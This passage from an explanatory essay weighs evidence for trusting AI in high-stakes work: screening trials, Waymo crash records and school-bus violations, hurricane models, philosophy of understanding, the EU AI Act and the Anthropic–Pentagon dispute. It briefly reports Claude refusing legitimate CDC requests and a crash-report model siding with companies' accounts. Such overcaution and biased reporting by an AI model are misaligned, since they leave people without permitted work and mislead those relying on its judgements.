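Even if AI had only matched ordinary screening, it would have been useful, because radiologists are in short supply and the same earlier analyses found that it cut their screen-reading work by 44%. The trial compared two complete ways of running a clinic, including the staff, so interpreting its results doesn't require knowing what the program understands about cancer. The program could have used a shortcut, like the classifier that treated rulers as a sign of skin cancer. The results would probably have revealed a shortcut that often led to deaths, but not one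 that rarely mattered.

### Waymo and human drivers

No comparable randomised trial exists for driverless cars, so researchers compare their crash records with those of human drivers. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet and runs driverless taxis in several US cities.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, is by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 and compares Waymo's driving with human driving in the same places, on the same kinds of day and at the same hours. Waymo vehicles had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 86% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (95% confidence interval 78% to 100%).

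Driving hours affect the comparison between Waymo and human drivers because taxis do a lot of night work. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., reaching about three to six times the average at weekends. People who drove at the same hours and in the same areas as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population, so comparing Waymo with the average driver would be unfair to Waymo.

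More recent figures have not gone through the same review. Waymo's public record for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, shows 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

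*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

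### Objections to the comparison

The hardest part of comparing driverless cars with human drivers is deciding what counts as a crash. Regulators required driverless-car companies to report even slight contact, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each company report and judged, subjectively, whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes.

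The researchers' main result would hold even if they were wrong about some cases. Waymo would have needed about 203 such crashes in 50 million miles to match the human rate. To reach that number, the researchers would have had to be wrong about 139 of the 308 crashes they set aside, or 45%, which is hard to believe.

Another complaint is that the average human driver sets a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not make a car safe. Their comparison shows what happens if Waymo's cars replace typical driving, not how they compare with alert, sober drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that also accounted for features such as automatic braking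 in newer human-driven cars. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so better equipment explains little of the gap.

A larger factor is that about half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures somebody. The empty cars do not explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

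Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo directly with human drivers, as Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) acknowledges. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate only about 1.1 vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time (e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33).

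The results also cover only some driving conditions. The IIHS study included no freeway miles, and Waymo's main cities get little snow. Waymo's cars can get help from remote staff, so the company's safety record partly reflects human judgment. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

In a small test of brittleness in ordinary work, Jang also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the crash reports and judge, among other things, whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. To check the model, Jang edited 50 of the reports. Adding a fact that should matter, such as an injury, raised the model's rating in 94% to 100% of cases. But changes the model was instructed to ignore, such as renaming the company, still altered the rating in about 18% of cases. The model also tended to adopt the companies' version of events. Of 26 crashes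 where the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way.

Because of these faults, Jang accepted a difference between driverless and human crashes only if it also appeared under a definition based on recorded injuries, airbag deployments and towing. The model was useful despite its brittleness because Jang had measured that brittleness and could check the model's results against this second definition.

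### Stopped school buses

Crash rates omit dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. Streetsblog USA (2026) raised this objection to the IIHS results, citing Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses or blocked emergency vehicles and bike lanes.

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall for 3,067 vehicles in the form of a software update, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). The defect could cause a car to slow down or stop for the bus and then drive past it while the lights were still flashing. Waymo said every affected car had the new software by November 17, before the formal recall.

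Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the update, and on November 9, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced an investigation into whether it had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents came after the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, which may mean that later changes worked, though citations depend on somebody recording the violation.

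The cars' failure was odd because they evidently responded to something and then carried on, whereas an inattentive driver might miss the bus altogether. The software may have treated the bus as an ordinary obstacle that it could pass once the way looked clear. A person who knows why the rule exists would keep waiting, since a child might still step out. But a timing error or a misread signal could also explain the cars' behaviour.

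It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars are more likely than human drivers to pass a stopped school bus illegally. Human drivers do it too, and a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered. Human drivers make this mistake individually, for their own reasons, but thousands of Waymo cars share the same software, so one flaw can put all of them at risk of the same error in the same situation. A good update can also remove the flaw from every car, whereas driver training can't correct all human drivers at once.

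Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The violations therefore did not affect its crash rate, and Waymo could have a far better crash record than human drivers while repeatedly breaking a rule that protects children.

Another unusual failure harmed a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. A vehicle struck her and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her along the road. Most drivers would realise that somebody they had just hit might be under the car. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October. Its record shows that Waymo's results do not automatically apply to other companies, even when their cars do the same job on the same streets.

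A driverless car can also be involved in a crash without being touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is consistent, but it would hide any tendency of driverless cars to provoke crashes between other people.

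### Hurricanes

Weather forecasters have an unusually good way of deciding how far to trust AI. They can measure how far a three-day forecast of a storm's centre was from its actual position. They can do this for many forecasts each season and compare AI with older models and human experts on the same storms.

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are about as accurate, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The center ranks the model among its best tools. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) reports that, in the 2026 season up to September 6, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five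 days, and roughly matched them on storm strength.

The model's forecasts can be judged by their errors, whether or not it understands hurricanes. Forecasters can also compare them with other models' forecasts before a storm arrives, and they still issue the official forecast themselves.

Forecast errors from part of an Atlantic hurricane season are a small sample, because a season averages about 14 named storms and forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together. An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose one model is always off by 100 miles, while another is off by 70 miles in 19 forecasts out of 20 and by 500 miles in the twentieth. The second has a lower average error, 91.5 miles, but a city deciding whether to evacuate might prefer the first. Forecasters would want to know whether the large errors come from a recognisable kind of storm, especially one that is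 rare in the training data.

### Faults too rare for a trial to find

A serious fault can go undetected even in a very large trial if it affects few people. Suppose the Swedish screening program had been useless on images from one uncommon machine, which clinics used for 1% of the women. About 530 women in the AI group would have had their mammograms on it, and at the trial's overall rate about four of them would have had cancer. If the program and the radiologists had missed all four, this would have added at most four cases to the 82 or so interval cancers in that group. Nobody would have noticed the increase, because the confidence interval ran from about 65 to 102.

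Researchers could find this fault in a laboratory test with a few hundred images from the machine, but only if somebody suspected it. Needing so few images is the main advantage of tests with altered questions and images over trials, although such tests cannot show how many patients a fault would harm. Operating records can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as the schools' reports did with Waymo, but only after the system has made the mistake in public.

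Those records are still poor for driverless cars. Companies do not have to publish their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of crash reports by hand, which they call unsustainable as the fleets grow. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, said in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

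## Whether trust requires understanding

Waymo's crash record and the Swedish screening trial are good evidence of how well those systems work, but little evidence of how much they understand. Many critics still argue that AI should not make ethical or high-stakes decisions because it is more brittle than people and understands less. That argument needs a further premise about what such decisions require. Possible premises are that a system needs understanding to be reliable, that people need to be able to foresee its mistakes, that moral decisions have to rest on the right reasons, and that somebody has to answer for them.

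### A good record

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors were right to use both because there was evidence that the drugs worked. London argued that if careful tests have shown a system to be accurate, it is a mistake to prefer a less accurate one just because people can explain it.

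London was writing about whether people understand the machine, but his argument also applies to whether the machine understands its subject. People rely on aspirin to treat headaches, for example, even though the tablet has no understanding of them.

The best reply is that a record covers only the conditions in which somebody collected it. Suppose a system has handled 3,000 cases in a row without a mistake. If it has a probability p of failing in each case, independently of the others, the chance of such a run is

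(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

A system that fails on one in 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 cases without a failure, so after 3,000 cases without one, we can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But that holds only if future cases come from the same mixture as past ones. A situation that arises once in 1,000 cases also has about a 5% chance of never having come up in the 3,000, and a situation that is new this year cannot have come up in past cases.

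*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. The new images may differ from those the model was trained on, although the patients are the same. A system can also change its own data. If a bank lends only to people its model approves, it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Drugs have a similar problem. One that is safe for adults may harm a child, so regulators approve drugs for particular uses and watch for side effects. London likewise recommended using AI systems only for tasks on which people have validated them. That is sensible, but it is easier with a drug, whose effect does not depend on how the doctor words the prescription. With a chatbot, it is hard to tell when a new request falls outside the tested task.

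Understanding would help a system handle untested cases. A driver who knows why cars must stop for a school bus has a reason to stop even in circumstances that no driving test covered. Evidence that a system understands its subject is therefore evidence of how it will behave in situations where it has no track record. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people who know why they should stop for a school bus sometimes drive past one. It also adds little if the system's track record already covers nearly everything it will encounter.

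### Mistakes that nobody expects

The Yale Review essay describes today's AI systems as performing extremely well "until, often unexpectedly, they don't." This matters because supervisors look for the mistakes they expect. A senior nurse checking a tired colleague's work will look for a misplaced decimal point in a dose, but she probably won't check whether he used the patient's room number as the patient's weight.

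Suppose that an office decides 10,000 claims for disability benefits each year, and that reviewers check every decision. The number of mistakes that get through is

claims × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

A human officer gets 3% of the claims wrong, and the reviewers catch 80% of these errors because they have often made the same ones themselves. An AI system gets only 1% wrong, but its errors are strange and the reviewers catch 30% of them. The numbers are invented:

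| Who decides | Errors | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 300 | 80% | 60 |
| AI | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| AI, with reviewers who know its weak points | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Person, no review | 300 | 0% | 300 |
| AI, no review | 100 | 0% | 100 |

The AI makes a third as many errors as the person, but more of its errors than the person's reach claimants. It would do better than the person if reviewers caught more than 40% of its errors. The best reply to the argument is that they might, because reviewers can study where a model tends to fail. Jang did something similar by measuring how easily irrelevant changes changed the output of the model that read crash reports.

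However, an accurate system may be harder to review than a poor one. The officer's reviewers find 240 errors in the 10,000 claims, while the AI's reviewers would find only 30. People who almost never find errors tend to stop looking carefully. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

If the errors are equally serious, an office without reviewers should choose the AI. The unpredictability of AI mistakes is therefore a reason to prefer people only where someone checks the decisions and is better at catching human errors than AI errors.

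Another danger is that one model can repeat the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 100 hospitals each see one patient with the same unusual combination of symptoms, and each hospital's doctor has an independent 1% chance of misjudging it. On average, one patient gets the wrong treatment, and the chance that more than five do is about one in 2,000. Now suppose all 100 hospitals follow the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it misjudges this combination for every patient. The average is still one patient, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 get the wrong treatment. A second opinion from another hospital would not help, because it would come from the same model.

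Hospitals could reduce this risk by using models from different developers, if the models fail in different cases. They may not, since altered photographs that fooled freely available models in the image experiments often fooled GPT-4o and GPT-5 as well.

### Deciding for the right reasons

Some philosophers think that a moral decision requires understanding why an answer is right, as well as getting it right.

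In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills (2009) distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. Her example is Eleanor, who believes on a trustworthy friend's word that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that it is wrong. But she could not explain why, and would not know what to think about a different case, such as eating an animal that had died naturally. For Hills, understanding why an act is wrong includes being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, and reach the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons are different.

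A model that repeats the usual verdict in its training text is in much the same position as Eleanor, except that it relies on the word of many people instead of one friend. GPT-4o-mini was in this position when it condemned shaving an old man about as harshly as shaming him. Hills describes understanding in terms of abilities, so researchers can test for much of it by changing the reasons in a case and seeing whether the verdict changes, and a future model could pass such a test.

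On other accounts, trust requires something that such tests could not establish. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts "reckoning", the kind of calculation that computers do extremely well, with judgement. Judgement in his sense requires a commitment to the world itself, not just to one's representation of it. A person with good judgement cares whether she has got things right and takes responsibility if she has not. Smith argues that current AI systems lack this commitment, so people should not give them tasks that call for judgement.

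Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make a similar argument about war in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and joins the army to kill its members. His country happens to be fighting a just war against them, and he kills only people a good soldier could also have killed. Many people feel that something is still wrong with sending him to fight. Purves and colleagues argue that if this is because he acts for the wrong reasons, a similar objection applies to an autonomous weapon, which cannot act for the right reasons either.

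The reply is that the people affected may care much more about the outcome than about the reasons behind it. Someone who lives beside an ammunition depot wants to know whether a missile aimed at the depot will hit her house, and cares little about the motives for firing it. If human crews hit ten wrong houses in a year and machines would hit five, five more families lose their homes under a rule that only humans may fire. Acting for the right reasons would have to matter a great deal to justify that.

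The hateful soldier is also a less clear example than he seems. Most of us would expect him to shoot a prisoner as soon as nobody was watching, which is a worry about his reliability. To test whether his motive matters in itself, we have to imagine being certain that he will always behave well, and that is hard to imagine of someone so hateful.

Many human decisions also fall short of Hills's standard. A benefits officer may apply a long manual without knowing the purpose of some of its rules, and a juror may vote with the majority because he wants to go home. We still let such people decide, though usually with a way to appeal.

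The demand for reasons is much more persuasive for some decisions than for others. A patient wants the radiologist to find the tumour and cares little whether the radiologist was thinking about the value of human life. But in criminal sentencing, a judge who chooses a sentence by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant, who was entitled to a decision based on what he did, even if a careful judge would have chosen the same sentence. The need for moral understanding is therefore a good reason to keep AI from deciding some cases alone, but it does not apply to every high-stakes decision.

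### Who answers for a mistake

An AI system cannot lose its licence, pay damages or feel ashamed, so someone else has to answer for its bad decisions.

Holding someone responsible for an AI system's decisions does not require the system to understand anything. A lift does not understand its passengers, but when one falls, the law can make the owner or the manufacturer pay. The law could treat the owners and manufacturers of AI systems the same way, so the need for responsibility does not by itself rule out automated decisions.

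A harder problem is to find someone who had a fair chance to prevent the mistake. Suppose a hospital asks a doctor to approve 400 recommendations from a model in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Her signature makes her responsible on paper, but she could not have examined most of the cases. The developer may say that the hospital used the model on the wrong kind of patient. The hospital may reply that the instructions were unclear, and that in any case the doctor approved the decision. A contract or law can assign duties in advance, but it must also give people enough time and information to carry them out.

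Answering for a decision means explaining it as well as compensating for the harm. An AI system can write a fluent explanation, but it may not describe how the system reached the decision. The same doubt applied to the rules that models gave for the ConceptARC puzzles. Compensation may be enough for a damaged parcel, but it is a poor substitute for an explanation when someone has lost custody of a child and wants to know why.

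How well people understand the system is what matters for this purpose. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she hopes research on the internals of models will reveal what kinds of mistakes they are likely to make and perhaps how to fix them. That would also help the doctor, who could spend her 72 seconds on the most likely faults.

### How the task changes the answer

These considerations matter least when someone can check the output easily and completely. If a model writes a proof in Lean, the computer checks every step, so it does not matter whether the model is brittle or what it understands. A model that fails nine times out of ten just costs more to run. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, because a valid proof of a different statement would not prove the theorem.

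Few tasks have a check as good as a proof. Mitchell said in the Quanta interview that even physics, which is close to mathematics, has many open-ended questions that nothing like a proof can settle. In most work, people can check some things and not others. In a few minutes, a lawyer can look up every case that a model cites, but she will need much longer to find out whether the model missed a better one.

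When AI gives advice and a person decides, the quality of the decision depends heavily on how well that person can tell good advice from bad. In the UK experiment with medical scenarios, people who consulted a chatbot chose the right response no more often than people who did not. The US military has also described its use of AI as advisory, saying that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Human review is a real safeguard if the officers have the time and information to disagree with the AI's suggestions, but if they approve nearly all of them, the AI is in practice making the decisions.

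Irreversible decisions without review are the hardest case, because nobody can catch a mistake or undo it. People still trust some machines to make them. A car's airbag deploys within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, without human review or any understanding of what is happening, and airbags have occasionally killed people. We trust them because they do one narrow job and engineers can test nearly all the conditions they will meet. A system that has to decide whether a man in a field is holding a rifle or a rake will meet far more varied conditions, and no test could include them all. To be trusted, it would need either a track record across a very wide range of conditions or strong evidence that it can handle cases outside that record.

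### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight, but not for understanding, in "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The European Commission's summary of *Article 15* adds that the instructions must declare the system's accuracy, and that the system should withstand errors and faults. Developers must also guard against adversarial examples.

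The law does not define "appropriate" with a number, which is reasonable, since an error rate that is acceptable for sorting job applications could be disastrous for a ventilator. But this means that much depends on the benchmarks the Commission has to encourage. Regulators would also need repeated trials, scored by a measure such as pass^k, to tell whether a system always fails the same cases or might fail any of them.

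*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and stay aware of automation bias. These duties address the problem in the benefits office fairly directly, because reviewers who know a system's weak points should catch more of its errors.

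But awareness alone may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that the duty is hard to enforce, and that the law focuses on developers and neglects the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A warning about automation bias will not help much if the doctor still has 72 seconds for each case.

The law is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. In the benefits office, if two reviewers each independently caught 30% of the AI's errors, together they would catch 51% (1 − 0.7²). That would leave 49 of the 100 errors, fewer than the person's 60. But if both overlooked the same strange errors, the second reviewer would add nothing.

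None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment came into force on July 27. The new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, which the National Law Review says include those used in education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, it is August 2, 2028.

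The Act does not cover defence, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Its requirements for human oversight therefore would not apply to a weapon that chooses its own targets.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In the United States, the main rule is a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Other weapons attack only targets that a person has selected, or have an operator who can stop them.

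The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each target. A commander can study an area, decide that the weapon is suitable and lawful to use there, and send it to find targets by itself. The commander's judgement then comes before the attack and depends on predicting how the weapon will behave.

In 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War, publicly disputed this question. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department asked to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of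 Americans.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. His main objection was to the state of the technology. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

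Relying on a weapon's track record is especially risky in war, because an enemy will look for whatever confuses the weapon. A weapon that performed well in exercises could fail as soon as the other side discovered which pattern of paint or netting made it misread a target. This supports Amodei's position, though it does not establish how a machine's error rate would compare with that of frightened soldiers under fire.

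A company's warning that its product isn't ready for a use the customer wants is more credible because it goes against the company's immediate commercial interest. But Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. According to the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. The absence of such concerns from other suppliers is very weak evidence that the technology is ready.

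The government's main argument was about authority. After the district court's ruling, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, quoted the institute's senior fellow Joel Thayer, who argued that publicly accountable officials should set the terms of war and that a supplier should not have a private veto over lawful operations. This is a good argument about who should decide whether to use a weapon, but an elected government can still choose equipment poorly, and the argument has no bearing on whether the weapon can distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

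The government had its own reliability argument. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. A Pentagon memorandum supporting the designation called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases, degrade over time or stop working during an operation if Anthropic disabled it.

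The district court found little support for this. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the model does not change by itself. Anthropic's restrictions on military use existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On August 27, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

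Still, a model that never changes can become unreliable when its surroundings change, as might happen at the hospital with the new X-ray machine. Models also sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix this.

A federal appeals court in Washington gave that kind of failure more weight when it voted two to one on September 25 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Anthropic worried that the model would act when it should not, while the government worried that it would fail to act when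 needed. The same system can fail in both ways, and reducing one risk can increase the other.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. According to Constantin, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September.

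As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, and Congress had passed no law on how reliable the department's AI models must be. So there was no public record from which to estimate how often such a weapon would attack the wrong people. The courts will not produce that record, because the case before them is about whether the government may exclude a supplier.
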